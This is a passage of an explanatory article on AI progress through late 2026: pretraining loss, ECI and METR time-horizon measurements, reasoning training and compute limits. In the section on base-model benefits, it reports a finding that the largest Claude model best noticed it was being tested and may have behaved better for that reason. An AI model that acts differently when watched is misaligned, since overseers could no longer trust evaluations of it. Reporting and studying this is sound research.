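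He worked out these pairings afterwards and stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at those levels. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who adds that nobody did predict them. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Even with the full loss record, he is in much the same position as the people who guessed about GPT-4's successor in 2023.

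The pairings are also less convincing for the newer models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no reasoning training, so their abilities probably came mostly from their base models, but the models with losses below 0.8 had a great deal of such training. Mowshowitz accepts that mathematical ability jumped when OpenAI switched to the model at 0.76, but doubts that the lower loss was the cause, since nearly everything about the models improves over time. OpenAI could test this by giving the same reasoning training to an older base model with a loss of 0.90 and seeing whether it solves the same problems, but it has published no such experiment.

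### Weaknesses of the measure

Pachocki's essay lists four weaknesses of loss as a measure of progress. One is that nobody cares about predicting code, so a lower loss is useful only if it comes with new abilities. Another is that loss leaves out progress made after pretraining, especially chain-of-thought reasoning.

A third is the unknown floor, which strongly affects the size of the improvement. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 would have removed 16% of the loss that a better model can remove if the floor were zero, and 48% if it were 0.6. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, while each small reduction brings a larger improvement in ability.

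Fourth, companies test on different text and train on different mixtures of data. They also use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, and this alone changes the loss. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and another cuts it into 200 longer ones. A model with a loss of 1.00 per token using the first tokenizer and a model with a loss of 1.25 per token using the second have the same total loss on the file, 250. Dividing that total by the file's length and converting to bits gives 0.36 bits per byte for both.

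Microsoft has avoided the problem for one model, MAI-2 Base. Mustafa Suleyman, the company's AI chief, announced that the model has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, which OpenAI let Microsoft use. The two companies also use the same tokenizer, so their figures are directly comparable. Suleyman said the model is at about the level of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. In the statement, which Mowshowitz reprints, he suggests that other companies may need to report bits per byte.

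No such comparison exists for Anthropic. Its loss figures run from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic tests on different data and uses different units from OpenAI. Only the shapes of the two curves are therefore comparable, and Anthropic's lower figures don't mean that its models predict text three times better.

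### Models with the same loss and different scores

The most useful figures for the 2023 conjecture come from models with nearly the same pretraining loss. Kaplan set the losses beside each model's score on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. These are the values that 机器之心 reports:

| Model | Reasoning training | Pretraining loss | AECI |
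|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes, much more | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | No | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than either, yet scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o and 12 lower than o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. The update that users nicknamed Claude 3.6 scored 3 points higher than Claude 3.5, and the reasoning model Claude 3.7 scored almost 8 points higher still.

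Nobody designed this comparison as a test, so it has the usual problems of a natural experiment. Two base models with the same loss on OpenAI's code may still differ in other ways, and both companies changed more than the reasoning training from one model to the next. The scores also combine the effect of that training with the effect of the longer answers it makes possible, which Ord tried to separate for Claude 3.7. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so comparisons within one company are more reliable than comparisons between the two.

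ECI points also don't measure ability the way centimeters measure length. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. So although o3 did better than GPT-4.5 on these benchmarks, the figures don't establish that reasoning training improved ability 2.2 times as much as the larger base model did.

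Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound." A network that predicts text well must have learned much of its content, so after ordinary tuning it should reach at least a certain level. How far it rises above that level depends on later training. At a loss of about 0.90, scores in the table range from 127 to 149, and nothing suggests that o3 had reached a limit. A rule based on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

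The claim that there is no upper bound is well supported, because one counterexample is enough to refute an upper bound and Kaplan gives several. The claim that there is a lower bound rests on a handful of models from two companies that are good at post-training. A careless developer could presumably turn a strong base model into a weak product.

Anthropic's 2026 models add another comparison of this kind. 机器之心 gives these values from Kaplan's charts:

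| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The internal August model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower. Fable 5.1 gained nearly 5 points over Fable 5 with a fall in loss of only 0.002, while Fable 5.2 gained another 5 points with a fall of 0.011. Still, the model with the lowest loss has the highest score, and scores generally rise as loss falls. Both stages of training were improving at once, so it is impossible to determine from these figures how much each contributed.

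### GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, as a research preview, and described it as its largest model so far. The company did not publish the model's parameter count or training compute. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had tried the model before its release, wrote that each half step in the version number means about ten times as much pretraining compute. By that rule of thumb, GPT-4.5 took about 2e26 FLOP.

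OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o.

GPT-4.5's results in OpenAI's launch announcement varied by task. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it answered 63% correctly, compared with 38% for GPT-4o, and it also beat OpenAI's small reasoning model, o3-mini, by a wide margin. A larger network trained on more text should have an advantage on a test of knowledge like this one. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.5 scored 71%, compared with 54% for GPT-4o and 80% for o3-mini. On the AIME mathematics contest, it scored 37%, compared with 9% for GPT-4o and 87% for o3-mini.

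A better base model therefore improved mathematics performance a lot, but reasoning training on a much smaller and cheaper model improved it far more. This fits the published figures, in which GPT-4.5 is ahead of o3 on loss but well behind it on AECI scores.

Users had trouble saying what had improved in GPT-4.5. Altman had warned that it was not a reasoning model and would not beat every benchmark, though he said it felt like talking to a thoughtful person. OpenAI's testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's 57% of the time for everyday questions and 63% of the time for professional ones. Karpathy found everything a little better, in ways that were hard to point to. He posted five pairs of answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 for his followers to vote on blind, and most voters preferred GPT-4's answer in four of the five pairs.

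On April 14, 2025, less than seven weeks after launching GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service on July 14. OpenAI said it was doing this because GPT-4.1 performed about as well or better on many important tasks at a much lower price.

GPT-4.5 tested only half of the conjecture, because OpenAI never released a reasoning version of it, so its results don't show that larger base models had stopped being worthwhile. If reasoning training had added 22 points to GPT-4.5, as it did between GPT-4o and o3, the resulting model would have scored 159, well above OpenAI's other models at the time. The true figure might have been higher, since better base models gained more from reasoning training in the chess experiment by Shen and colleagues. This estimate is rough, because the points are not equal units and GPT-4.5 would have been very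 slow and expensive to train on millions of long answers.

A better base model may also bring benefits that AECI doesn't measure. According to 机器之心, Kaplan agrees with OpenAI's finding that models complete more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls. He also compared four Claude models that went through later training at the same time. In automated tests for misaligned behavior, or behavior the developer didn't intend, the score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

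### The rapid fall in loss in 2026

Two days after Pachocki's essay, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of his data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It plots each model's loss against its release date and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is seven times as fast. The calculation excludes OpenAI's unreleased model. 机器之心 reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration range from four to ten times, depending on the fitting method.

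The slower rate is an average of two very different periods. Most of the decline before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and then the loss hardly changed for almost three years. A forecaster in 2025 who looked only at models since GPT-4 would have seen little progress in pretraining.

OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investments in computing power, and in smaller part to AI systems doing some of the work. He adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

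In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) makes a similar case in more detail, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved its problems all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. By then, OpenAI also had more computing power than its earlier runs had used. GPT-6.2 followed Spud by about five or six months. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for one or more larger, partly overlapping runs. gw does not claim to be certain, but considers this the leading explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

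More compute alone probably doesn't explain the fall. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, and it used ten times as much compute if Karpathy's rule of thumb is right. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2, the loss fell by another 0.115, more than three times as much. If each tenfold increase in compute had kept lowering the loss by 0.034, OpenAI would have needed roughly a thousand times GPT-4.5's compute or more, which is not feasible. This comparison is crude because it relies on two models and an unofficial compute figure, but the gap is so wide that OpenAI must have learned to get much more from each operation, unless the measurement is misleading. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP each, covered in a later section, also suggests that methods improved.

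If OpenAI was mainly catching up on delayed work, the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is cleared. If AI systems are doing a growing share of the research, the loss could keep falling as fast or faster. OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss 0.029 below GPT-6.2's, so the decline had not stopped by November. But the chart shows that model before its release and the others only when they became products, often months after training, which makes the latest progress look faster than it was.

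### Could the acceleration be a measurement artifact?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also used an older tokenizer than GPT-4o, and OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut text into fewer and longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o's loss would look slightly too high next to GPT-4's, hiding some of the progress between them. This could help explain the flat stretch, but not a sudden fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed something similar again.

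A change in the training text is harder to rule out. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on more code, or on code that looks more like its own, their loss on this test would fall faster than their general ability rose. Pachocki gave the same warning about GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to 机器之心, Kaplan listed ways to alter a model's measured loss without making the finished product any worse, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or how the test text is formatted. He was thinking of companies that want to stay under a limit, but a developer could also alter the loss unintentionally.

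Anthropic's record is a partial check, because it comes from different models and test data. METR updated its analysis after Kaplan's essay and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

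Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for an internal model in November, a rate of about 0.043 a year, roughly twice the earlier one. Part of the speedup may come from the dating, because internal models appear on the chart before any release. Anthropic's record therefore supports a moderate acceleration at most, and it is little evidence for or against OpenAI's sevenfold figure.

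### Why benchmark scores did not accelerate as well

METR found no acceleration in OpenAI's benchmark scores in early 2026, either on ECI or on its own METR Capability Index. One might expect an acceleration if OpenAI's base models started improving seven times as fast, especially given Pachocki's view that small gains in loss should bring larger gains in ability as loss nears its floor.

On December 5, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich published a possible explanation, which Techkoll describes. They think models differ in how well they predict each token and in how well they use many tokens to work on a problem. Loss measures only the first ability. Both indices also reward the second, because they let a model write as much as it needs. OpenAI's progress has shifted between the two abilities over time.

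Suppose a company's models gain 14 index points a year. In 2025, 12 of those points come from better use of long answers and 2 from a better base model. In 2026, 4 come from better use of long answers and 10 from a better base model. The index would stay on trend while the loss curve bent sharply.

METR labels the note as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports, and the researchers offer the idea as a hypothesis. The hypothesis fits an opposite case from two years earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models. OpenAI's loss was flat throughout that period. The blogger nostalgebraist adds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the acceleration was at first visible only in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models had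 a similar acceleration in late 2025, which may mean that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later.

The hypothesis also implies that OpenAI's models should have improved much faster in 2026 than before on tests that forbid a chain of thought, where only the first kind of progress counts. Researchers could check this. If the models did not improve faster, it is more likely that lower loss on OpenAI's code has become less useful for other tasks, or that the fall in loss is partly an artifact.

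## Measured abilities of released models since GPT-4

Loss records describe base models, but users get products with added reasoning training, tools and time to work through problems. Comparing these products with GPT-4 is difficult because most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a 57-subject exam on which GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. Since 2024, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so models can't legitimately score much higher.

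Researchers address this problem in two ways. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), while METR uses a single set of tasks that take humans from a few seconds to about 30 hours.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark at the same time, choosing the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

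score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. On a benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 would score 12%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 170 would score 88%. A model at 190 would score 98%, and further gains in ability would barely raise the score. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be placed on the same scale, as long as other models link their benchmarks.

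The formula doesn't determine the zero point or the size of a point. Epoch AI set these by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that the index can combine many benchmarks, but its points don't correspond to anything outside the scale.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra then reached 169. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November, scoring 173.4 according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and 174 according to Epoch AI's newsletter, which described the score as ahead of the earlier trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. Fable 5.2 scored further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 did above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

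These scores are not interchangeable with those on Anthropic's AECI. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports an ECI of 161 for Claude Fable 5, which scored 169.9 on AECI. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, ECI rose by about 12 points and AECI by 9.5. The measured size of a recent improvement depends on which benchmarks the index includes.

### How METR estimates time horizons

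METR's unit is easier to picture. Its suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt them, usually about four times per task, and averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead. Each model then tries every task six times, with tools, and a program grades the results. For each model, METR fits this curve:

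ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task and t is the time a person needs to complete it. α is higher for stronger models, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

If β is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is one hour, the model's 80% horizon is 12 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, also found 80% horizons roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons.

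Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a one-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for an hour. The chance of success also varies among one-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

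The table gives METR's 50% horizons, mostly as Lee reports them:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours |

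From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in just under three years, doubling about every five months. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025.

The newest figures are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could help establish an upper limit. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

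The choice of tasks affects older comparisons too. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger suite of tasks. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The new tasks alone made the ratio of the GPT-5 estimate to the GPT-4 estimates two to four times larger.

Nguyen and Fithian found another problem when they reanalyzed METR's data for 26 models. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

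Their finding matters for the reasoning half of the conjecture because the rise in time horizon from GPT-4 (4 minutes) to o1 (40 minutes) falls mostly within this flat stretch. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between the two models, so the rise looks like a tenfold gain from reasoning. The gain was probably real, but smaller than the tenfold figure suggests. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

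### METR's November 2026 update

Longer tasks would restore the upper limit, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on such a task, since some would have to leave their jobs to do it.

METR published a new set of measurements on November 20. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report fast progress in the skills that AI research needs, and find that these skills have become more difficult to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones and found that some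 abilities are still improving exponentially.

METR also added open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. In one, the models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, the models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level on test design that METR calls "borderline above the bar," while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

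Hard-to-verify tasks are difficult both to train on and to measure, because reasoning training and automatic benchmarks both need answers that a program can check. A benchmark made only of checkable tasks will therefore tend to overstate how much reasoning training helps with other tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

### Open problems in mathematics and computer science

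Ordinary mathematics benchmarks also need known answers. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. That score leaves almost no room for improvement, but it doesn't show whether a model can answer a question that no mathematician has answered. In October 2026, models solved several famous open problems.

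An internal Anthropic model proved that two basic problems in computer science can be solved in fewer steps than researchers had assumed possible. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The known methods took about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and researchers assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. They assumed the same about the exponent of 3 for APSP, the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the lower exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, but the result matters because computer scientists had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems had no faster solution.

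OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had solved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI dates the proof to October 18 and its translation into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, to October 19.

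The third case shows how much such a proof can depend on earlier work. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it.

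The dates of these proofs don't show how much computation went into finding them, but a related project gives some idea of the scale. Fermat's Last Theorem was proved in the 1990s, but formalizing the proof in Lean is a huge task. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 scored 35% on an evaluation of this work, up from 21% for the best earlier Claude model. A team of 1,000 agents then finished the formalization in 30 hours. That is up to 30,000 agent-hours on one theorem, far more than any ordinary benchmark allows.

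### Success rates and easy questions

In May 2026, METR's estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon alarmed many people online. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He considers reliability the main weakness of generative AI, and a 50% horizon doesn't measure it.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on METR's earlier suite. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The difference would be much greater at higher success rates. With β at 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 95% horizon of about 32 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 5 minutes.

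Nobody has measured a 99% horizon, so the last two figures are extrapolations from the curve. METR explains that measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects the 99% horizon to do the same. If it does, Marcus is right about current reliability, but models would still become reliable on long tasks later. The delay depends on β. At 0.6, the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon by nearly eight doublings, or about three years if each doubling takes five months.

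Models can also be unreliable on questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 such questions. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and every slightly changed version of a question, the average fell to 86%. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance without showing its worst.

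The test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the researchers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. Small random errors would also produce a drop of this size, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get five independent tries all right only 86% of the time. More informatively, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A model that misreads a picture can reason well and still answer wrongly, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text.

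### Benchmarks compared with work inside AI companies

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that many of them are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR itself lists several differences from real work, including that its tasks never involve cooperating or competing with others and that mistakes rarely carry a penalty.

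In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap using OpenAI and Google figures on tasks that their own staff had given to AI agents. He estimates that the 80% horizon on these tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes a correction for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

Naam compares these with horizons predicted from ECI scores. Among models that METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five ECI points. If ECI scores rose 14 points a year, the horizon would grow sevenfold in that time. Predictions made this way were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

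Part of the gap comes from the human times. METR's testers were new to each task, like a freelancer or a new employee, and someone who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. A one-hour task in METR's suite could therefore take an OpenAI researcher six minutes, which would reduce the gap to three to four times. Naam's comparison also uses predicted horizons. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own tests is Mythos Preview's 4 hours, 15 times OpenAI's figure.

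Growth over time is a better test, because a constant difference between the two kinds of hour would cancel out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives rough estimates of the horizons. The 50% horizon would have risen from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months, which is close to the pace on METR's benchmark. But the 80% horizon would have risen only from 13 to 16 minutes. Two data points per month are too few to establish either trend, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than benchmark extrapolations predict.

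If that pattern holds, it counts against METR's expectation that horizons at different success rates grow together. Another explanation is that staff hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hide progress on tasks of a given difficulty. The success rate of OpenAI's agents also varied by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code to run finished models.

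Epoch AI ran a smaller test of six models on tasks that its own employees do (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Separating the causes

Marcus also objects that much of the recent progress came from tools, such as programs that run code or check answers, and not from larger models. If he is right, rising scores are weak evidence that more scaling will help.

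The best evidence that a model's surroundings matter comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, the software that connects a model to a task and manages what it remembers. The same model scored 62.7% in the standard setup of the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark. According to a footnote in the announcement, OpenAI's harness changes two settings to match real use more closely, and neither change targets ARC-AGI-3 specifically.

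A difference of 37 points between two setups is larger than most differences between models. It also makes OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8%, hard to interpret, because the footnote about the harness applies only to Astra. But the harness explains only part of the variation in scores. Mowshowitz reports that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7% in Anthropic's own setup and 79% in the standard one, where it did much better than Astra. The foundation's Greg Kamradt called Astra a significant leap in solving unfamiliar problems and learning efficiently.

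Tools also depend on the model that uses them, since a code interpreter is of little use to a model that can't write working code or notice a wrong result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons to better reasoning, better use of tools and greater reliability. This explanation fits both Marcus's view and that of people who credit the models.

The scores of released models show how much they improved overall, but not how much each change contributed. From one release to the next, a company may change the model's size, training text, reasoning training, tools and thinking time, and it publishes few of the details. A 14-point rise in ECI combines the effects of all these changes. Measuring the effect of one requires comparisons in which most of the others stay the same.

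Thinking time is the easiest factor to compare because users can often set it themselves. The testing company Vals.ai ran Claude Opus 5 on a programming benchmark at five effort levels. The score rose from 76.7% at the lowest level to 89.8% at the middle one, then fell to about 88% at the two highest because the model wrote more complicated programs with more errors.

For size, the closest public comparison is between two recent Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and the larger Fable 5.2. Both have reasoning training, so the comparison comes nearer to the 2023 conjecture than GPT-4.5 did. Mowshowitz gives these scores:

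| Benchmark | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) | 58.7% | 74.6% |
| STEM professor bench | 53.7% | 61.8% |
| CursorBench (coding) | 58% | 60% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| ProgramBench (programming) | 91.2% | 85.6% |

The larger model did far better on the two science tests, about equally well on two others and worse on the last. Mowshowitz finds it no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic has not published either model's size or training data, so some of these differences may be unrelated to scale.

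## Estimates of how much further the inputs can grow

Companies keep the sizes of their models secret, but outsiders can estimate how many chips and how much electricity, money and text a larger model would need. These estimates put an upper limit on how far developers can scale by a given date. They can't be used to predict what the resulting model could do or whether anyone will choose to build it.

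### Why models stopped growing after GPT-4

Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 took roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which draws on Epoch AI's research, says GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP to continue that trend. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

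One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and possibly many more. He considers the H100 about three times as good as the A100, so a run 48 times larger than GPT-4's, which reportedly used 25,000 A100s, would need 400,000 H100s for the same period. By one estimate, OpenAI used 44% of its computing power to answer users, which left the equivalent of 280,000 GPUs for all training and experiments. Josh You told Transformer that tying up so many chips for one run "would be pretty irresponsible."

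xAI's Colossus in Memphis was probably the only data center large enough for such a run, so other companies would have had to split the work between sites, which is less efficient.

Large models are also expensive to run, as GPT-4.5's prices showed. This is partly because a model runs efficiently only if its parameters fit in the memory of a group of chips with very fast links between them. At one byte per parameter, GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters take up 1.8 terabytes, while a standard server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes of memory. Reasoning training makes this problem worse because the model has to write millions of long answers. Newer hardware has relaxed the limit. A pod of Google's Ironwood chips holds about 50 terabytes, enough for tens of trillions of parameters.

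Reasoning training also offered a cheaper way to improve, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something better by the summer of 2025. Epoch AI explains GPT-5 by saying that OpenAI could build a superior reasoning model by then, but could not build and properly test a much larger base model. GPT-4.5 had given the company little reason to wait for a larger model. You believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

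These explanations all treat the pause as temporary. Two less hopeful explanations are that OpenAI tried to scale up pretraining and failed, as gw argues, or that larger models had stopped bringing worthwhile gains. The rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 is evidence against the second, but it is consistent with either a shortage of chips or a technical problem that OpenAI eventually solved.

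### Larger training runs in 2026

By late 2025 the shortage was easing. Altman had said OpenAI would have more than a million GPUs by the end of the year, and its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had begun operating. By Lee's figures, Microsoft's Atlanta site could deliver about 1.4e27 FLOP in three months.

OpenAI's Spud and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview followed in the spring of 2026. You had not expected a run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. Some outsiders nevertheless guessed that both models had used about that much compute, because 200,000 H100s could do such a run in three months and each company had more computing power than that. Having enough chips shows that a company could have done a run of that size, but it is poor evidence that the company did, as Anthropic's figures soon suggested.

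### Anthropic's disclosure about training compute

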